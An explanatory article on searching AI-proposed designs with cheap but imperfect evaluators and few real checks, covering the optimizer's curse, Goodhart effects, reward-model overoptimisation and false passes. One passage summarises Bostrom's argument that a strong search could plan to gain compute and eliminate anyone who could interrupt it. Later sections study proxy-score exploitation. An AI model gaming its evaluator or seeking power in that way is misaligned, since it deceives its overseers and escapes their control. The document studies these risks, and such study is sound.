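# Searching AI-proposed designs safely with an imperfect evaluator and few real checks

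## The loop of proposing, scoring and checking designs

In automated design search, software generates many candidate designs (such as enzymes, alloys, scheduling programs or aircraft wings), a fast scorer ranks them, and people test a few for real. The method exists because designs are much easier to generate and score than to test. Generating another thousand candidates takes little effort, and a learned model or simulator can often score each one within seconds. Making an enzyme and measuring what it does takes a laboratory, staff and time. People therefore use the scores to choose which designs to test, even though the scores are sometimes wrong.

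Scoring errors are a minor problem in a small search but a serious one in a large search, because a candidate can reach the top of a long list either by being good or by getting a score that is too high. Telling these cases apart with only a few real tests is a recurring difficulty in this subject.

### One round of the loop

The *proposer* is the system that generates candidate designs. It might be a generative model of proteins, or an evolutionary search in which a language model keeps editing its earlier attempts. The *base distribution* is the spread of designs the proposer produces before anyone selects on score, and many of these designs are mediocre. The *search width*, N, is the number of candidates scored before someone picks one.

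The *evaluator* scores designs and takes few resources to run, but it can be wrong. It may be a learned model, a simulator, a suite of software tests, or another AI acting as judge. Some evaluators return a number, while others return only a pass or fail. The *winner* is the candidate with the highest score in the pool, whether or not it works.

The team then picks a few candidates for a *check*, an expensive measurement of what the design really does, such as a laboratory assay or the full training run of a neural network. The *check budget* is the number of checks the team can afford in one design campaign. *Screening* means using the evaluator to decide which candidates to check. The team can also spend checks on an *audit* to learn how often the evaluator is wrong. Screening and audits share the same budget, and a check that is useful for one may be a poor choice for the other.

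In the last step of the loop, checked designs become training data for the evaluator, starting points for the proposer, or both, and the next round begins. Not every project has a next round. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish online optimisation, which keeps querying the real objective within a limited budget, from offline optimisation, which has a fixed set of past measurements and no further queries. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, point out that even a project with many rounds eventually stops gathering data because resources are finite. Anyone who picks a design after that point without checking it is relying on the evaluator's score alone.

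*Over-prediction* is the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds a design's true value. For example, if a model predicts that an enzyme will stay stable up to 70 °C but it falls apart at 60 °C in the laboratory, the over-prediction is ten degrees. A *false pass* is a bad design that a pass-or-fail evaluator accepts. *Overoptimisation* means selecting so hard on the evaluator's score that true quality stops rising, or falls.

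### Three working loops

*Computer-guided enzyme engineering of PET hydrolase mutants towards improved PET affinity* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for improving PET hydrolase, an enzyme that breaks down the plastic used in drinks bottles. The software starts from the enzyme's structure, introduces mutations at chosen positions in the active site, and models the shape of each mutant. It then "docks" the target molecule into each mutant to estimate how strongly the two would bind, and ranks and filters the results. The mutation step is the proposer, the docking score is the evaluator, and the matching check is a laboratory measurement of how fast a mutant digests plastic. The pipeline uses binding affinity as a proxy for catalytic efficiency, but an enzyme can bind a molecule tightly and still cut it slowly. Scoring takes fewer resources than laboratory work, though it still ran on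 a cluster of 20 nodes with 64 cores each.

Proposing and scoring designs is half of the loop, and testing them in the laboratory is the other half. *Thermostable Carbohydrate-Active Enzymes for High-Temperature Biomass Conversion* (2026), a review of heat-resistant enzymes, describes a shift from a linear workflow, where experiments only validate a design, to one where each batch of results retrains the model that guides the next batch. *Recent advances on protein engineering for improved stability* (2025) describes researchers who improved the enzyme nitric oxide dioxygenase by directed evolution, which means repeatedly mutating a protein and keeping the best variants. They updated a model with new data after every round. The same review finds machine learning especially useful where laboratory screening is expensive or slow. Errors in the model are also hardest to catch in those cases.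 Methods vary widely in how much they use laboratory feedback. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* (2026) describes a range from protein language models, which can rank mutations with no laboratory data on the target, to automated facilities that build and test variants in a closed loop. Those facilities are still limited by which assays a machine can run.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves computer programs by repeated mutation and selection. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. In each round, the system draws earlier programs and their scores from a database and uses them to build a prompt. A language model returns edits, the scoring function runs the edited program, and the result goes into the database for later rounds. The language models are the proposer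 and the user's function is the evaluator. The function can test programs in stages of increasing difficulty, so that weak ones never reach the resource-intensive tests. A separate language model can grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity. In the commercial version, which InfoQ (2026) describes, Google's service generates the programs and the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines.

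The compute needed to score a design depends on the problem. Novikov and colleagues give a range from a few seconds on one device to around 100 compute-hours for a single program. In mathematics, proposing a design often takes more compute than scoring it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, note that a call to a language model usually takes far more compute than evaluating a graph. They therefore evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to a search through millions of objects.

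If every program runs its own search against the same scoring function, far more candidates are scored than there are programs, which matters for counting N. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* caps one experiment at 100,000 programs, with a default of 100, but someone who took either number for the width of such a search would undercount the candidates scored.

In program search, the check is harder to identify. For some mathematical problems the evaluator is nearly a full check, because a computer can verify exactly that a procedure for multiplying matrices is correct and count its multiplications. In engineering, the evaluator can be further from real use. According to VentureBeat, AlphaEvolve scored kernels (small, heavily used routines) by their actual running time on Google's TPU chips, but scored its data-centre scheduler on a simulator that Google built from historical workloads.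 The check on the scheduler is live operation, where Google Cloud reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. This figure measures performance in the data centres rather than the simulator, though Google is reporting on its own product. AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues built it, excludes tasks that need manual experiments, such as laboratory work.

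Wing design gives the clearest comparison of the time and computing needed for scores and checks. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which optimisers and AI agents design wings for flight near the speed of sound. Each wing has 38 adjustable variables, and the aim is a high ratio of lift to drag. The optimiser or agent is the proposer. The evaluator is AeroTransformer, a learned model that scores a wing in about a second. The check is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), a detailed numerical simulation of the airflow, which takes 30.4 processor-core hours on average. One run allows up to 4,096 scores and 32 checks. At those rates, all the scores take a little over an hour, and the 32 checks use about 970 core-hours.

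This check is itself a simulation, and a team with a wind tunnel would call the same CFD code its evaluator. Yang and colleagues show that their pipeline treats wing shapes consistently, but they do not present their tests as independent validation of its aerodynamics. A check is defined by its role in the loop, so each project has to establish separately how accurate its check is.

### Other names for the same parts

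The literature has no settled vocabulary, and "oracle" is the most confusing term. Fannjiang and Listgarten use it for the cheap learned model and call real measurements the "ground truth". Kim and colleagues call the cheap model a "surrogate" and use "oracle" for the function that gives a benchmark its official scores, which is nearly the opposite. "Evaluator" is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues call CFD their "high-fidelity evaluator", although CFD is the check in their loop. Georgiev and colleagues use "evaluator", "fitness function" and "verifier" for a single component. Other papers call the evaluator a "proxy" or, in work on training language models, a "reward model".

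### A running example

Suppose a team wants a better enzyme. Its proposer has generated 10,000 variants, and 100 of them are good, meaning their real activity exceeds a threshold the team set in advance. The team doesn't know which ones. The evaluator scores all 10,000, and the team has money for 100 laboratory checks.

The figures in this example are invented round numbers, and the number of good variants matches the number of checks only by coincidence. A check here settles whether a variant is good, although real measurements are noisy. The example leaves open how accurate the evaluator is and what kinds of mistakes it makes, because nearly everything depends on that.

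### Clearing a bar and being the best

The team might want one variant that meets its threshold, or it might want to identify the best of the 10,000. Fannjiang and Listgarten cover both aims with one formula. Let *x* be a design, *y* the property that matters, and *S* the set of acceptable values of *y*. The task is to find the *x* that maximises P(*y* ∈ *S* | *x*), the probability that the design's property has an acceptable value. For a superconductor, *S* could be every critical temperature above some threshold, or only the maximum.

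The formula is the same for both goals, but they require very different evidence. One successful check of a variant is enough to show that it clears the bar, even if the evaluator was badly wrong about every other variant on the list. To show that a variant is the best, the team needs evidence about every rival, including those that the evaluator ranked low and nobody made. With 100 checks for 10,000 variants, the only evidence against most rivals is the evaluator's scores.

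The difference is clear in mathematics, where there is no measurement noise. Novikov and colleagues report a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method, in use since 1969, needed 49. Anyone can verify that the new procedure uses fewer multiplications, but this does not prove that 47 is impossible. Even for 3 × 3 matrices, nobody knows the minimum. Showing that nothing better exists requires a proof about all the alternatives, which searching alone cannot supply.

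Most practical projects only need a design that clears the bar. A company that wants a working enzyme can accept that a better one may have been ranked 6,000th and never made. But a team can easily show that a design clears the bar and then claim that it is the best, because the top-ranked design looks like the best one on the list. WingBench guards against a related mistake by separating the choice of what to test next from the choice of what to recommend. It grades the recommendation privately, so the grade never feeds back into the search.

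### Wasted checks and harmful designs

A check is wasted when the evaluator rates a design highly but the expensive measurement finds it bad or returns no result. Across the WingBench studies, 4,009 of 6,629 CFD requests returned no score, mostly because the software could not build a usable grid around the wing or the flow calculation broke off. The learned model was trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicts strong scores in regions where the CFD pipeline is unreliable. The number of checks available to a campaign limits the waste, and the type of failure can help guide the next proposal.

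The check budget doesn't limit the harm a bad design can do once it is put to use. A bad design can get through because nobody checked it or because the check measured the wrong property. For example, an enzyme could pass a test of its activity but cause allergies in the people who handle it.

Some designs from these searches reach production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a circuit the system proposed went into the next generation of TPUs, and that another result changed how Spanner, Google's large database, compacts its stored data. There is no sign that either is faulty, but a flaw found in finished chips costs far more to fix than one found in a simulator. Avoiding wasted checks also doesn't protect against harm, because a team can raise the share of its checks that come back positive every year and remain as exposed as before to any defect its assay doesn't measure.

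One source of the fear that a search could return something dangerous, and not merely useless, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In the chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, he argues that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous even if people built it as a plain tool with no will of its own. A programmer who doesn't know how to solve a problem can write down a formal criterion of success and have the machine search for something that satisfies it. Ordinary software does this with weak searches, but a powerful and general search may satisfy the criterion in a way the programmer never intended and would never have wanted. Limiting the machine to reporting its answer gives little protection, because the user may then follow the plan or build the device. Bostrom adds that running the search could itself be dangerous, since a process sophisticated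 enough to plan its own work might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. He thought the searches of his day were far too weak to find such plans, and he supports his claims about strong search with reasoning, not experiments. Unintended solutions can arise even if the machine doesn't seek power, as long as the criterion leaves something out and the search is strong enough to find solutions that exploit the omission. Both conditions are matters of degree.

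## Why the highest-scored design disappoints

The highest-scored design tends to fall short of its score, even when the search is weak and the evaluator is reasonable. Picking the top score is enough to cause this if the evaluator makes some errors. A design is more likely to score highest if the evaluator overrates it, so the winner's score is usually too high, even when the errors average zero across the whole pool.

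*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. A 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, traces the term to Smith and Winkler. The blogger co-wrote a similar paper in 2007, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

### How selection turns unbiased errors into over-prediction

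Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the average disappointment from choosing that option is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these figures and gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal distributions. If W is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is truly best, then W's estimate is at least as high as B's and W's true value is at most B's. W's over-prediction is therefore at least as large as B's. The estimates don't affect which option is B, so B's over-prediction averages zero. W's average over-prediction therefore can't be below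 zero, and it is above zero whenever the errors sometimes change which option comes top.

The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, it usually comes top anyway, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. The best option comes top 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. Their 2006 paper printed 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. With a gap of two standard deviations, the correct figure is 0.21 and the printed one was 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes still carry the old table, which makes the disappointment seem to shrink much faster than it does as the gap widens.

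### A worked example

Suppose each design's true value and the evaluator's error on it are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum. An average design is worth 0, and about one design in 100 is worth more than 2.3. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scored of 100 designs scores about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5, on average. With 10,000 designs, the average maximum draw is 3.85 and the top score averages about 5.4.

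True value and error contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both have a mean of zero, the expected true value of a design with score *s* is

*s* × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

| Search width N | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Over-prediction | Best true value in the pool |
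|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's true value by about one unit and the over-prediction by the same amount. With a less accurate evaluator, true value makes up a smaller share of the winner's score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, that share is only a fifth, and the highest-scored of 10,000 candidates scores 8.6 but is worth 1.7.

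The evaluator can still be very useful for screening, even though its scores are unreliable as forecasts. The enzyme team has 10,000 variants, 100 of them good, and money for 100 checks. If the distributions in the table applied, the 100 highest-scored variants would include roughly 27 good ones, while 100 variants picked at random would include about one.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each score toward a prior estimate of how good such options usually are. In the worked example this means halving every score, and the winner then performs as forecast on average. Halving improves the forecast but doesn't change which design ranks first. The ranking changes only if the evaluator is more reliable for some designs than for others and the team shrinks the less reliable scores more. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions and it is unclear where they would come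 from. A team can't tell how much to shrink the scores without knowing how large its evaluator's errors are.

Statisticians also try to estimate a winner's true value from the data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several methods and finds that none is best in every case. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, does best when the options are similar. Resampling often has low error when the options differ moderately. Methods like these need separate noisy measurements of the same options. A learned evaluator usually gives a design the same score every time, so scoring the winner again provides no new evidence about it.

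### How over-prediction grows with search width

The rate of growth depends on how rare large errors are. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the chance that one exceeds a level *t* falls roughly as exp(−*t*²/2σ²). Among N independent errors, the expected number above *t* is about N times that chance. This number falls to one at *t* = σ√(2 ln N), so the largest error in the pool is about that size. For 10,000 candidates the formula gives 4.3σ, a little above the exact average of 3.85σ. The winner has this full error if all the candidates are equally good, and a smaller one if their true values differ, because a high true value can also put a design on top.

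In an unrefereed preprint from August, *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove a general version. They assume errors that average zero and are "sub-Gaussian" with scale σ, roughly meaning that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of that spread. The winner's expected over-prediction is then at most 2σ√(ln N). They also show that for some pools with independent normal errors it is at least (1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the level that one standard normal draw in N exceeds. For 10,000 candidates the two bounds are 6.1σ and 2.4σ. Both grow in proportion to √(ln N), so they establish the order of growth but not the constant factor.

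This growth is slow. Squaring the search width, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, multiplies √(ln N) by only 1.41. A team whose evaluator has small, well-behaved errors can therefore search very widely before over-prediction dominates the scores.

The calculation also assumes that each candidate's error is independent of the others. Positively correlated errors reduce the disappointment, as Smith and Winkler show with two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to rate each option too high or too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one rating is too high, in which case the analyst picks an overrated option. If both ratings always err in the same direction, that chance falls to 50%, and the winner's rating is correct on average.

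When a search keeps editing earlier designs, the evaluator's errors are likely to be correlated, because it tends to misjudge closely related designs in the same way. The effective number of independent errors is then smaller than N. But the evaluator may overrate a whole family of designs. That family can fill the top of the list, and its members will then tend to fail their checks together.

### Why average accuracy is no protection

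People often judge an evaluator by R², the share of the variation in true values that its scores account for. But R² is an average over all the designs, and the search uses only the very top of the evaluator's ranking.

Suppose half of 10,000 candidate designs are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The evaluator scores every design exactly, except for one worthless design that it scores at 1.1. The true values have a total squared variation of 10,000 × 0.25, or 2,500, and the evaluator's total squared error is 1.1², or 1.21. R² is therefore 1 − 1.21/2,500, or about 0.9995. Despite this nearly perfect R², the worthless design has the highest score and would be selected, whereas picking a design at random would produce a good one half the time.

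Ma and Zhao prove that, for any R² below 1, an evaluator can reach that R² and still give its highest score to the worst candidate available. Conversely, an evaluator that adds 100 to every true value has a terrible R² but always picks the best design, because it ranks the designs correctly.

They also show that two evaluators with the same mean squared error can lead to opposite results. In the example with 10,000 candidates, changing the one wrong score from 1.1 to −1.1 leaves the squared error and R² the same, but a good design now gets the highest score. Squared error counts overrating and underrating a bad design equally, although only overrating it can cause it to be chosen.

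Constructed cases show only what is possible. To see what happens in practice, Ma and Zhao fitted 432 evaluators on three design tasks where every candidate's true value was known. The tasks drew on 1,728 settings for training a model and 15,625 neural-network architectures. They compared each evaluator's R² with its regret, the true value lost by taking the evaluator's winner instead of the pool's best candidate. Under the least favourable of six conditions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.54. R² was therefore some guide to the winners' quality under that condition, but not a reliable one. One of the failures in the 10,000-candidate example is also easy to avoid, because checking the top two designs would have turned up a good one.

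### Light and heavy tails

In the worked example, more search always improved the winner. That result depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how common very large errors are. The normal distribution has a light tail, meaning that its extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values keep appearing as the sample grows.

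With normal errors, a high score is good evidence of a high true value. A design can reach a score of 5.4 with a true value of 2.7 and an error of 2.7, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 5.4. The first is about 1,500 times as likely, because one very extreme draw is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones. With heavy tails, a high score usually comes from one enormous term, which is the error if only the errors have a heavy tail.

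*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about designs whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Raising the threshold corresponds to searching more widely. Both theorems assume that the evaluator's error is independent of a design's true value.

- If the error's tail is light enough, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected designs also grows without limit.
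- If the error has a heavy tail and true values have a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value falls back to the average of the base distribution.

In the heavy-tailed case, the search returns a design with a very high score that is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. This outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

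Quality can also begin to decline at ordinary search widths. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example has a bug that adds 10 points to one design in 1,000, regardless of quality. The highest-scored of 100 designs is then worth about 1.6, slightly less than before, because a pool that small usually contains no buggy score. The highest-scored of 1,000 is worth only about 1.0, because 63% of such pools contain at least one buggy score, which is nearly always the highest. The highest-scored of 10,000 is worth about 1.1, because the search now picks the highest-scored of around ten designs with the extra points. Since the bug always adds the same amount, even wider searches would slowly improve the selected design. With heavy-tailed errors, quality does not recover this way in the long run, because larger errors keep appearing.

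A small trial of the evaluator could easily miss a bug like this. A team that tested 100 random designs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no buggy scores.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are evaluators trained to predict which answers people prefer. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The distributions looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, where the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause the kind of catastrophe their theorems describe.

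This result is mildly reassuring about two fairly small models. Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores, which only suggests how the errors are distributed, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any search to cover. The experiment provides no evidence about docking programs or flow simulators.

Newer papers may use "heavy tail" in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems concern the distribution of the errors. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use it to describe the distribution of scores between 0 and 1 when many candidates score near the maximum, and they recommend more cautious selection in that case.

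### When errors depend on true value

If the evaluator's error is independent of a design's true value, the evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes on bad designs as on excellent ones. This is a strong assumption, because an evaluator trained mostly on mediocre designs will probably make different mistakes on outstanding ones.

Kwa and colleagues show that the highest-scored design can disappoint even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, true values are standard normal, and the evaluator is exact for every design worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the designs in between, the error is normal with a variance of 4. A score of 8 then almost always belongs to a middling design with a large error, because designs worth 8 are extraordinarily rare.

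As the search widens, the winner's true value tends to 1, because a design worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a high score than a design worth 0, so the winners cluster near the top of the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues say the limit is 0, which appears to be a slip. Their point still holds, because the winner's true value levels off however wide the search becomes, even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed.

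This kind of dependence may explain why true quality has fallen in experiments where the evaluator's scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest it is the most likely reason for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but add that the reward models in that study may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Having people check the answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as the evaluators. A language model proposed answers, and the researchers selected for high evaluator scores in two ways. Best-of-N keeps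 the highest-scored of N answers, while reinforcement learning trains the proposer to earn higher scores.

They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far selection has moved the output away from the base distribution. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 for N = 100 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting true quality before selection to zero, they fitted two formulas for true quality R:

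- Best-of-N: R = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator and the selection method. In both formulas, quality rises to a peak and then falls. At the peak, the benefit of slightly harder selection equals the extra damage from the evaluator's errors. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The decline is gradual in terms of the number of candidates, since under the formula a peak at N = 100 would mean that quality returns to its starting level at about 5 million candidates. The evaluator's score keeps rising throughout, so nobody can locate the peak from the scores alone.

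Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at N = 60,000. They also found that larger evaluators and more training data raised the peak, and that evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain why true quality peaks and then falls. With independent normal errors, true quality rises whenever the score rises, as in the worked example. A fall requires another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on the design. Gao and colleagues interpret the shortfall in α as the ordinary effect of selecting on noise. Their formulas describe the decline that β produces but don't explain it.

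The formulas have held up in later work, though their exact shape is somewhat uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends them to training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fits there too, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, fits about equally well.

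The main revision concerns training data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion, and search widths up to 8,192. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the gain in true quality is at most

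*s*√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)}),

where *s* is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller term, the gain can grow as √K, as Gao and colleagues had observed. Once K passes the data term, harder selection can't raise the ceiling. Their upper and lower bounds imply that the useful search width grows somewhere between √M and M. Searching usefully among 100 times as many candidates would then take between 100 and 10,000 times as many training comparisons.

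In the experiments, the peak in true quality grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the amount of training data. For the smallest evaluator, √(ln M) and ln M fitted about equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), and ln M fitted slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. For the larger evaluators, √(ln M) fitted better when the comparisons were free of noise. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting, so it is fairly safe to conclude that more training data raises the peak very slowly. The theory gives a ceiling on quality but doesn't predict the fall after the peak. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a learned model to stand in for true quality, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

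### Individual problems can get worse while the average improves

All these curves are averages over many questions. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) examines each question separately, using existing public collections of AI-written answers. One collection has 127 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with 10,000 solutions to each problem from an 8-billion-parameter model and another 10,000 from a 70-billion-parameter model. Fitas set aside 2,000 solutions per problem and scored each of the remaining 8,000 by how often its final answer appeared among those 2,000. This score served as the evaluator, and the benchmark's answer key served as the check.

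As the search width rose from 1 to 4,096, the smaller model's average correctness rose from 0.768 to 0.882, but 14 of the 127 problems lost more than one percentage point of correctness, and one of those lost 48. The larger model's average rose from 0.931 to 0.968, but three problems lost more than a point, and one of those lost 36. The number of problems that lost more than a point stayed about the same when Fitas divided the solutions in ten different ways, so the choice of split doesn't explain it.

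The scoring method may explain how this happens. Suppose a model solves a problem 48% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A wide search almost always selects that wrong answer because it is more common, so accuracy falls from 48% for a single attempt to nearly zero. On most problems the right answer is the most common, and the same search removes occasional mistakes.

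The same pattern appeared in code with a different evaluator, which scored programs by the share of AI-written tests they passed. Across 164 programming tasks, raising the search width from 1 to 100 lifted average correctness from 0.536 to 0.715 for the smaller model and from 0.737 to 0.788 for the larger. But correctness fell by more than one percentage point on ten tasks for the smaller model and on four for the larger, with worst losses of 72 and 60 points. These are old collections of answers to fairly easy problems, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. A team designing a single enzyme has only one problem to solve, and it can't tell from a good average over past campaigns whether its evaluator favours a wrong answer to that problem.

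## Retrying until a checker says yes

A *checker* is a pass-or-fail evaluator, such as a suite of software tests, and doesn't count as a real check. The obvious way to use one is to keep generating designs until one passes. Retrying can't make the accepted design any more likely to be right, though it seems harmless because every try carries the same risk of a false pass. With an evaluator that gives continuous scores, by contrast, a wider search turns up larger errors.

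### The ceiling

Suppose a fraction *p* of proposals are right, every right one passes, and a wrong one passes with probability *f*. A single try then has three possible outcomes:

- The design is right and passes, with probability *p*.
- The design is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*.
- The design is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

The team throws away the failures and tries again, so the design it finally accepts is a random draw from the designs that pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is right is

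*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Retrying increases the chance that some design passes, but it doesn't make a passing design more likely to be right, because the number of tries doesn't appear in the formula.

With *f* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, a checker accepts 20 right designs and 8 wrong ones out of 100 proposals, so an accepted design is right 71% of the time. If *p* is 0.01, as with the enzyme team's 10,000 variants, the same checker accepts the 100 good variants and 990 bad ones, so an accepted variant is good only 9% of the time.

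With *N* tries, the chance of ending up with a right design is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the chance that a single try passes (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). For the enzyme team, *s* is 0.109. Ten tries give a good variant 6% of the time, a false pass 62% of the time and nothing at all 32% of the time. A hundred tries almost always produce a pass, but it is false 91% of the time, so the extra tries mostly replace finding nothing with accepting a bad enzyme.

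### Weak models and weak tests

The ceiling is lowest when *p* is small, so hard tasks and weak proposers should yield the most false passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each task's original tests as the checker. For the real check, they used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and counted any program that passed those as correct. The proposers ranged from small open models such as Vicuna 7B and Code Llama, through Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command family, to GPT-4o. Most supplied at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

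Models that were right less often on a single try had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, and the relationship was close to linear. Even with unlimited retries, several models would be less accurate than GPT-4o on one try. Similarly, the proposer in the example above, with its 71% ceiling, can never match a model that is right 75% of the time on its first try.

One of the false passes came from a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. The program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Much of the overall effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

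Mathematics shows a similar pattern when people read the whole solution, not just the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Such solutions persisted as the number of samples grew, and they made up a larger share on harder benchmarks. But size was a poor guide to which proposers were weak, since a 70-billion-parameter general model had a higher share of these solutions than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model.

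The formula treats *f* as a property of the checker, but *f* also depends on which model produced the mistakes. Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which studied language models as checkers, suggests that weak models' mistakes are easier to catch because their solutions contain obvious contradictions, while a strong model carries an early mistake through an otherwise coherent solution.

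This seems to conflict with the result of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two measurements are different. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85% (invented figures). With Iyengar's two values of *f*, their ceilings are 88% and 95%. The strong model's ceiling is still higher, but the gap is much smaller than if *f* were 0.1 for both, which would give 53% and 98%. A team that changes its proposer therefore has to measure *f* again.

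### When a false pass has a cost

A bug in released software can be much worse than no software, but so far a false pass has counted as no worse than finding nothing. To account for the difference, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0 and a false pass a penalty of C. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per HumanEval task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of tries, assuming computing was free. At C = 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

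There is a best number of tries because tasks differ in difficulty, even though every try on a given task carries the same risk. Easy tasks tend to get a right answer within a try or two, so the tasks left after several failures are mostly hard ones, where an answer that passes the checker is more likely to be wrong.

Their theoretical model shows this with two kinds of task, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model has a 0.87 probability of solving an easy task on each try, and 0.13 for a hard one. Every correct program passes the checker, and so does a quarter of the incorrect ones.

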